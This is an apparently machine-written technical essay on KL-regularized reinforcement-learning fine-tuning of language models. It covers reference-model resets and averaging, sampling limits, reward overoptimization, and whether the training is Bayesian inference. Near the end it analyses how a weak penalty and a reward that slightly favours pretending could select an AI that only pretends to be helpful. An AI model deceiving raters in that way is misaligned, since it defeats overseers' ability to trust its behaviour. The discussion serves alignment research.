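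Resets can also make drift look smaller than it is. At the end of the fourth optimization, the KL from the latest reference is only 0.14, but the KL from the original model is 2.31. A developer who tracks only the KL in the training loss would see a small number in every cycle while the policy moved steadily toward the worthless reply. The extra movement is useful with a reliable checker, and may be necessary to reach rare right answers, but repeated resets remove the protection that a fixed $\beta$ provides against a flawed reward model.

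### Averaging the reference model

A smoother method moves the reference a little at every step. Zhang and Ba use an exponential moving average, in which the reference weights become

$$\theta_{\text{ref}}\leftarrow\kappa\,\theta_{\text{ref}}+(1-\kappa)\,\theta,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights and $\kappa$ is slightly below 1. Averaging weights is not the same as averaging log-probabilities, but the two are close when the models are similar. If we treat them as equal and assume that the policy reaches its optimum before each update of the reference, every update adds $(1-\kappa)/\beta$ to the exponent of the reference. After $T$ updates, the policy has an effective coefficient of

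$$\frac{\beta}{1+T(1-\kappa)}.$$

With $\kappa=0.99$, 100 updates halve the effective $\beta$, as one full reset does. The effective $\beta$ keeps falling as long as training runs, so an averaged reference slows the policy's movement without limiting its total distance.

The analysis by Zhang and Ba reaches the same conclusion without assuming complete optimization at every step. They study the lag, which is the difference between the policy's weights and the averaged weights. If the reward gradient $g$ stays constant, the lag in one direction of weight space settles at

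$$\frac{s\,g}{1-\kappa+s\beta\lambda},$$

where $s$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ measures how strongly the model's outputs respond to changes in that direction. For a fixed reference, $\kappa=1$, and the policy stops moving once it reaches this distance. For $\kappa<1$, the policy and the reference keep moving together at a constant distance. The lag is stable only if $s\beta\lambda$ stays below $1+\kappa$ in every direction, so too large a penalty can make training diverge.

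Zhang and Ba raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, from 50.8% with GRPO to 53.9%. On HotpotQA, where a 3-billion-parameter model answers questions with a search engine, the score rose from 29.7% to 45.8%. They used both the averaged reference and their more accurate KL estimate in each experiment, so the results don't show how much the averaging contributed. Earlier methods, including TR-DPO and WARP, also used averaged references but penalized the KL over whole replies instead of single tokens.

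Some penalties keep the model close only to the policy that generated the latest batch. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) includes one in its GRPO baseline for small models trained from scratch. Without it, the error rose during training on tasks with a single reward at the end. This kind of penalty limits the step size, which can stabilize training, but it adds no lasting pull toward the original model.

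### Replies that training never samples

The tilted optimum raises the probability of every high-reward reply, including those the reference model almost never gives, but actual training can reward a reply only after sampling it. Liu and colleagues point out that the same limit applies to whole problems, since a model that never samples a right answer to a problem gets no signal to improve on it.

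*DAPO* samples 16 replies per problem. If the success rate is 0.1%, only 1.6% of these groups contain a right answer, so it takes about 63 groups on average to get one. *DAPO* and *Magistral* both discard groups in which all replies earn the same reward, which saves compute but doesn't supply the missing right answers. The same limit applies to a rare solution to an easy problem. A solution with probability one in a million has a 1.6% chance of appearing in 1,000 groups of 16, even if other right answers appear in every group.

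Mistral's developers also filtered problems before training. They had a model attempt each problem 16 times and removed those it never solved or solved too easily. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 44% chance of failing all 16 attempts, and one that solves it 1% of the time has an 85% chance. To avoid losing too many hard problems, they trained a stronger model on the first selection and used it to grade the full set again. After also removing problems with doubtful answers, they kept 38,000 of 501,000 mathematics problems.

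*DeepSeek-V3.2* uses nucleus sampling, which excludes rare tokens, and applies the same cutoff when computing the policy's probabilities during training. This prevents extremely unlikely tokens from becoming training targets and helps keep the model's language consistent. The cutoff also sets small prior probabilities to zero at each step. Finite sampling thus makes the starting model's influence stronger than the formula implies, even at $\beta=0$.

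### Which model is the prior

The policy usually starts as a fine-tuned model, sometimes one that has already learned to reason at length. The *Skywork* test, for example, started from a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

If earlier training was itself a tilt with reward $r_1$ and coefficient $\beta_1$, a second tilt gives

$$\pi(x)\propto\pi_{\text{pre}}(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_1(x)}{\beta_1}+\frac{r_2(x)}{\beta_2}\right),$$

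where $\pi_{\text{pre}}$ is the pretrained model. We can read the result as two successive updates of the pretrained model, or as one update of the model that the first stage produced. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning doesn't start from an explicit reward, however, so its contribution to the exponent is usually unknown. That contribution can matter more than the reward in the final stage, because the success rate after tilting depends so strongly on the success rate before it.

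Models released as "base" models may already have learned to answer questions. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 models answered every question even without a template, the wording that surrounds the question in a prompt. They suspect that the pretraining data included questions paired with answers. The template also changes the prior. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five mathematics benchmarks without a template, 26.5% with its own chat template and 0.0% with the one used for DeepSeek-R1. When reinforcement learning starts from a bad template, much of the gain may therefore come from recovering abilities that the same weights already show with another prompt.

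### One network for every prompt

The formula treats each prompt separately. If all replies to a prompt earn the same reward, their distribution should stay exactly the same, and so should the distribution of replies to any prompt that training never uses. But a neural network uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on one prompt can change replies to others.

Training on some prompts can change a model's answers to others. Learning to check a calculation on one problem may make right answers more likely on problems where training never sampled any, but training can also damage unrelated abilities. *DeepSeek-V3.2* combines reasoning, agent tasks and training on general preferences in one reinforcement-learning stage because separate stages can cause a model to forget what it learned earlier. In the exact solution, updates on separate sets of prompts wouldn't interfere, and their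 order wouldn't matter.

The damage isn't always large, even without a KL penalty. After Mistral trained a model on text alone, the model kept or improved its ability to understand images, follow instructions and call external functions. *DeepSeek-V3.2* trained separate specialists for domains such as mathematics and programming, then trained a single model on data from all of them. That model performed only slightly worse than the specialists, and further reinforcement learning closed the gap. One network can apparently nearly match the performance of several separately trained policies, though benchmark scores don't show whether it preserved their full distributions.

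Developers can also protect earlier abilities by mixing ordinary language-model training into reinforcement learning. He and colleagues cite methods that replace the KL penalty with a supervised loss of this kind. If $d(x)$ is the distribution of the example texts and $\gamma$ is the weight of the loss, the combined objective is

$$J(\pi)+\gamma\sum_x d(x)\log\pi(x).$$

The new term rewards the policy for giving probability to the examples, whatever their reward. If $\beta=0$, the term acts as a forward-KL penalty toward the example texts. If $\beta$ is positive, the optimum generally differs from the tilted distribution. Suppose the examples for the four-reply prompt always give C, with $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0.5$. C's probability rises from 14% to 38%, while B's falls from 47% to 34%. C is now more likely than B, even though their rewards are equal and the reference model gives B a higher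 probability.

If the example texts come from prompts that reinforcement learning never uses, a fully flexible policy could optimize the two terms separately, so the supervised loss wouldn't change the optimum on the rewarded prompts. In a real network, the supervised loss can still affect the policy's behavior on those prompts through the shared weights.

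## Is this Bayesian inference or only the same formula?

The tilted optimum has the form of a Bayesian posterior, but that alone is little evidence that the training is inference, because any policy that gives nonzero probability to the same replies as the reference model is the tilted optimum for some reward. Calling the training "inference" is informative only if it explains why the training works, or if the reward is evidence about some fact.

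### The double-dissociation argument

Korbak and colleagues argue that inference does explain why the training works. Neuropsychologists speak of a double dissociation when one patient loses a first ability but keeps a second, and another patient shows the reverse. Korbak and colleagues use the term for a similar pair of observations:

1. Reward maximization without divergence minimization makes a language model degenerate.
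2. Divergence minimization without reinforcement learning works well. Their examples are distributional control and ordinary supervised training.

They conclude that KL-regularized reinforcement learning succeeds because it minimizes a divergence, not because it maximizes a reward. They think the method can correctly be described as reinforcement learning, but that this description doesn't explain why $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ should be subtracted from the reward.

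The claim about degeneration had good support in 2022, including a model from Khalifa and colleagues that wrote the same sentence over and over. The evidence from later runs is mixed. Lambert shows a run with $\beta=0$ in which the distance from the reference model rises and then fluctuates, which he calls a healthy shape. In Kruszewski and colleagues' theorem-proving experiments, the model trained without a penalty lost variety but was more useful for anyone who wanted a single proof. Collapse is certain at the unpenalized optimum, but a run that stops earlier can still produce a good model.

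The evidence for divergence minimization is also mixed. Distributional control kept text varied but often fell well short of its targets. It shares much of its technique with reinforcement learning, including policy-gradient updates and baselines. It still samples replies, scores them and reinforces the better ones, though it no longer aims to maximize a fixed reward.

Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would be too strong. If the target were the reference model itself, minimizing the divergence would change nothing, and the average reward in the four-reply example would stay at 0.41. Matching a target improves the replies only because the reward shaped the target. The argument supports the narrower conclusion that a model can learn from a reward without maximizing it, and often keeps more variety that way.

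### Can a good optimizer do without the penalty?

Korbak also presented the argument in an online essay. In the comments, Jacob Hilton, who worked on the overoptimization experiments with Gao and Schulman, questioned whether the explicit KL penalty matters. He expected that, as long as developers optimize the policy only a little, any method that raises the reward while controlling how much the policy changes can work. With well-chosen settings, PPO could work without the KL term because it already limits how fast the policy changes.

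Korbak found this plausible, but answered that early stopping and PPO's clipping are implicit KL penalties, so we can still see these methods as updating a prior. He is right in the idealized case where every step is an exact tilt. Stopping early then gives the tilted optimum for a larger $\beta$.

Ordinary gradient training is harder to interpret as Bayesian inference. In the earlier run without a penalty, B and C had equal rewards, yet B went from 3.3 to 9.9 times as likely as C by the time 90% of the replies were good. Tilting would produce that change only if B's reward were higher than C's by $\beta\log(9.9/3.3)\approx1.1\beta$. The stopped policy still has the form of a posterior, but for a different reward from the one used in training. Korbak's answer shows that the starting model keeps its influence, but not that training conditions this model on the intended reward.

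Hilton also thought the reinforcement-learning view would become more useful with heavier optimization, because a policy must then balance trying new replies against repeating successful ones. Korbak agreed that poor exploration can make collapse worse, but answered that the optimal policy is itself the problem, so finding it more reliably wouldn't help.

Both points can be true, because even a well-chosen target doesn't help a policy find a rare correct proof. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* supports Hilton's concern. It shows that the popular approximation that treats reinforcement learning as inference can perform poorly even on very basic problems, where an agent must consider what it will learn from its actions. With a small modification, the approach yields algorithms that provably perform well. The tilted optimum has a similar limitation, because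 it is defined as if every reply's reward were already known, so it includes no value for trying a reply to learn its reward.

### Is variety the goal?

Paul Christiano, who had helped develop RLHF, liked the separation between choosing a target and approximating it, but he doubted that a model should stay random. He argued that if one output looks best, the model should usually produce it. If users want varied outputs, he thought the reward should include variety directly, and that staying close to web text is only a shortcut to it.

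A small example supports him. Suppose exactly one of two methods solves a problem, the first with probability 60% and the second with probability 40%, and the model gets two attempts. Always using the first method succeeds 60% of the time. If the model can't remember its first attempt, and the reward is 1 when at least one attempt succeeds, the best policy chooses the first method with probability $p$ to maximize

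$$0.6\left(1-(1-p)^2\right)+0.4\left(1-p^2\right).$$

The success rate peaks at 76% when $p=0.6$. A model that remembers its first attempt can try each method once and always succeed. Reward maximization therefore produces variety here without a KL penalty, because the reward depends on both attempts together.

Christiano still valued the penalty because it keeps the policy exploring and slows its changes enough for the reward model to stay accurate. Korbak replied that web text may already be close to what people want, so developers could learn its distribution first and then learn how to adjust it. Adjusting it should be easier than learning good behavior from scratch, because the reward model only has to be accurate on text similar to web text. He added that a Bayesian shouldn't trust a reward model blindly.

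This is a good reason to keep a prior when the reward is unreliable. It doesn't determine which prior developers should use, and the reference model is usually an instruction-tuned model whose distribution may differ from that of web text. The reason is also weaker when a reliable checker supplies the reward. When a commenter asked about models that use search engines or talk to people, Korbak said the disagreement was mostly philosophical. A developer who wants a decision-maker may need the original distribution only as a means to that end, while one who wants a source of knowledge and common sense may value it for its own sake.

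### When the reward is evidence

For a pass-or-fail checker, the Bayesian reading becomes literal as $\beta$ approaches zero, because the policy approaches the reference model conditioned on passing. In *Interactions with other approaches*, part of their work on conditioning predictive models, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues give the example of a reward of 1 if a camera frame contains a cat and 0 if it doesn't. The hypotheses are the outputs the reference model might have produced, and the evidence is that the output contains a cat.

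Developers can also request outputs with a particular reward by using a decision transformer, a model that predicts the reward before it produces the output. Conditioning the four-reply reference model on a reward of exactly 1 gives B 77% of the time and C 23%, and never gives the overrated reply D. Hubinger and colleagues value this control but warn about requests for rewards far above any in the training data. A careless user could make a decision transformer more dangerous than ordinary reinforcement learning.

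The second case of literal Bayesian inference is a log-probability reward, like the earlier one for inoffensive text. It gives exact conditioning only at $\beta=1$. Hubinger and colleagues recommend building rewards this way, by asking people how likely an output is to have some property and taking the logarithm of their answer.

Suppose a rater gives two replies probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 of having a desired property. At $\beta=1$, tilting triples the odds of the better reply relative to the other. At $\beta=0.1$, it multiplies them by $3^{10}\approx59{,}000$, which counts the rater's one estimate ten times, as if ten independent raters had each given it. A comment on the essay by Hubinger and colleagues similarly likens the weak penalties common in practice to Bayesian updating on a pretend dataset that contains each example 50 times.

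Hubinger and colleagues write that removing the penalty makes the update infinite, as if the observation were absolute truth. This fits the cat reward. But with a log-probability reward, $\beta=1$ already treats the property as certain, and weakening the penalty further selects replies the rater is more and more confident about.

If developers can't obtain a probability, Hubinger and colleagues suggest at least bounding the reward to limit the size of the update. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the update can change the odds between two replies by a factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$. This factor is about 2.7 at $\beta=1$ but about 72 billion at $\beta=0.04$, so a bound provides little protection when the KL penalty is weak.

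### What fixes β for an arbitrary score

Most learned rewards are neither events nor log-probabilities. Statisticians have a wider framework for such cases, called generalized Bayesian updating, which replaces the likelihood with a loss $\ell(\theta,y)$ that measures how badly a parameter $\theta$ fits an observation $y$:

$$\text{posterior}(\theta)\;\propto\;\text{prior}(\theta)\,\exp\Big(-w\sum_i\ell(\theta,y_i)\Big).$$

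The generalized update is Bayes' rule when the loss is the negative log-likelihood and the weight $w$ is 1. Fan describes the tilted optimum as a generalized update with $e^{r/\beta}$ as a "pseudo-likelihood". The reply replaces the parameter, $-r$ replaces the loss, and $1/\beta$ replaces $w$.

In statistics, the data can often determine the weight $w$. Suppose we measure a length $n$ times and use the squared error as the loss. With a flat prior, the posterior is a normal distribution with variance $1/(2wn)$. If single measurements have a standard deviation of $s$, their average has a variance of $s^2/n$. The two variances match when $w=1/(2s^2)$, and we can estimate $s$ from the scatter of the measurements. A larger $w$ would make the posterior too narrow, which we could detect by repeating the measurements.

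Nothing comparable determines $\beta$. A frozen reward model gives a reply the same score every time, so repeated scoring produces no scatter to measure. The posterior also isn't an estimate of a single true reply, so we can't check whether it is overconfident. Developers can try several values of $\beta$ and keep the one that gives the best replies, but this doesn't measure the strength of the evidence. Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian view offers limited guidance on such choices.

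Ziegler and colleagues used a controller that adjusts $\beta$ to reach a target KL. The developers therefore decide in advance how far the policy should move, whereas in ordinary inference the evidence determines how far beliefs move.

Reward models trained on human comparisons come closer to having a natural scale. Under the standard choice model, the probability that a reply $x$ beats a rival with reward $R$ is $\sigma(r(x)-R)$. When the rival is much better than $x$, this probability is nearly proportional to $e^{r(x)}$. If $R=5$, a reply with reward 1 wins 1.80% of the time and one with reward 0 wins 0.67%, a ratio of 2.69 compared with $e\approx2.72$. Tilting at $\beta=1$ is therefore approximately the same as conditioning on the reply beating a much better rival once, and tilting at $\beta=0.1$ is approximately the same as conditioning on ten independent wins.

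This gives $\beta$ a meaning only if the rewards keep their original scale. If developers halve all the rewards to normalize them, $\beta=0.1$ corresponds to five wins instead of ten. The wins are also hypothetical, since D has a reward of 2 because the reward model is wrong, and ten new raters would not all make the same mistake.

### The hidden-author reading

A reference model learns from text by many kinds of people, so we can picture it as choosing a hidden author $z$ with probability $p(z)$ and then writing as that author would:

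$$\pi_0(x)=\sum_z p(z)\,\pi_0(x\mid z).$$

Tilting the replies also changes the authors' weights. Multiplying each author's replies by $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ and adding them up gives

$$\pi^*(z)=\frac{p(z)\,Z_z}{Z},\qquad Z_z=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid z)}\!\left[e^{r(x)/\beta}\right].$$

An author gains weight if the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over that author's replies is higher than the average over the whole reference model.

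In the four-reply example, the reference model's probabilities match those of a mixture of two authors. A careful author has a prior weight of 90% and writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A showy author has the other 10% and writes A, B and D with the same three probabilities.

| $\beta$ | $Z_z$, careful author | $Z_z$, showy author | Weight of the showy author |
|---|---|---|---|
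| $\infty$ (reference model) | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1.69 | 2.15 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 3.56 | 8.28 | 0.21 |
| 0.25 | 22.4 | 315 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 8,811 | 48.5 million | 0.998 |

The showy author comes to dominate as the penalty weakens, even though the two authors behave identically 90% of the time. For this one prompt, the authors are only another way to describe the same optimum. Tilting doesn't change the probability that each author wrote a given reply.

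The authors matter for other prompts. Suppose the careful author gives false answers to a medical question 2% of the time and the showy author 50% of the time. The reference model is then wrong 6.8% of the time. If training at $\beta=0.25$ changed the mix of authors for every prompt, this error rate would rise to 31%, even though training never used the medical question. The formula for the tilted optimum predicts no such change, because it applies to each prompt separately.

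The two readings also combine evidence differently. Suppose training uses 20 prompts structured like this example, with $\beta=1$. The tilted optimum gives the showy author a weight of 12% on each prompt. A Bayesian who believed that one author wrote all 20 replies would multiply the odds of the showy author by $2.15/1.69\approx1.28$ for every prompt, and would end up 94% sure that the showy author wrote them. KL-regularized training is exact conditioning of replies, which is a different calculation from updating a belief about one lasting author. A real network could behave more like either, depending on how it generalizes, which the objective doesn't determine.

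### One reward, several conditions

Even if training selects an author, the reward may not determine which one. Hubinger and colleagues consider a model trained to be helpful, which could end up modeling a very helpful AI, an AI that pretends to be helpful, or simply helpful text. Similarly, a reward for beautiful images could lead to a more beautiful imagined world, images that suit one rater's taste, or a person in that world who wants the rater's approval.

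The formula for author weights shows what the reward can and can't separate. For two authors,

$$\frac{\pi^*(z_1)}{\pi^*(z_2)}=\frac{p(z_1)}{p(z_2)}\cdot\frac{Z_{z_1}}{Z_{z_2}}.$$

Suppose a sincere helper has a prior weight of 95% and a pretender 5%, and both write the same replies to the training prompts. Their $Z_z$ are equal, so the pretender keeps 5% at every $\beta$, and more training of the same kind doesn't change this. If the pretender knows what raters like and always scores 0.1 higher, its odds grow by a factor of $e^{0.1/\beta}$, which raises its weight to 89% at $\beta=0.02$. A prior that favors sincerity helps, but a reward that consistently favors pretending outweighs it once the penalty is weak enough.

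All of this assumes that the trained model still works like a conditioned predictor of text, which Hubinger and colleagues call the RLHF conditioning hypothesis. Training might instead produce something else, such as an agent with goals of its own. Hubinger and colleagues think a KL penalty would be an effective way to make the hypothesis true if the theoretical result holds in practice. They do not believe the proof covers early stopping or PPO's limits on each step. But they suspect that the kind of KL regularization may not matter much, because the explicit penalty did not increase gold reward in the experiments by Gao and colleagues.

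Hubinger and colleagues count loss of variety as a sign that trained models differ from the Bayesian limit, and worry that the models may also differ in more harmful ways. This sign is ambiguous, because the Bayesian limit can itself have little variety. A cleaner test is whether equally rewarded replies keep the relative probabilities they had in the pretrained model. Hubinger and colleagues also see a possible benefit in the loss of variety. A pretrained model gives some probability to text that no human would write, and a model that avoids such text could be a safer predictor of people.
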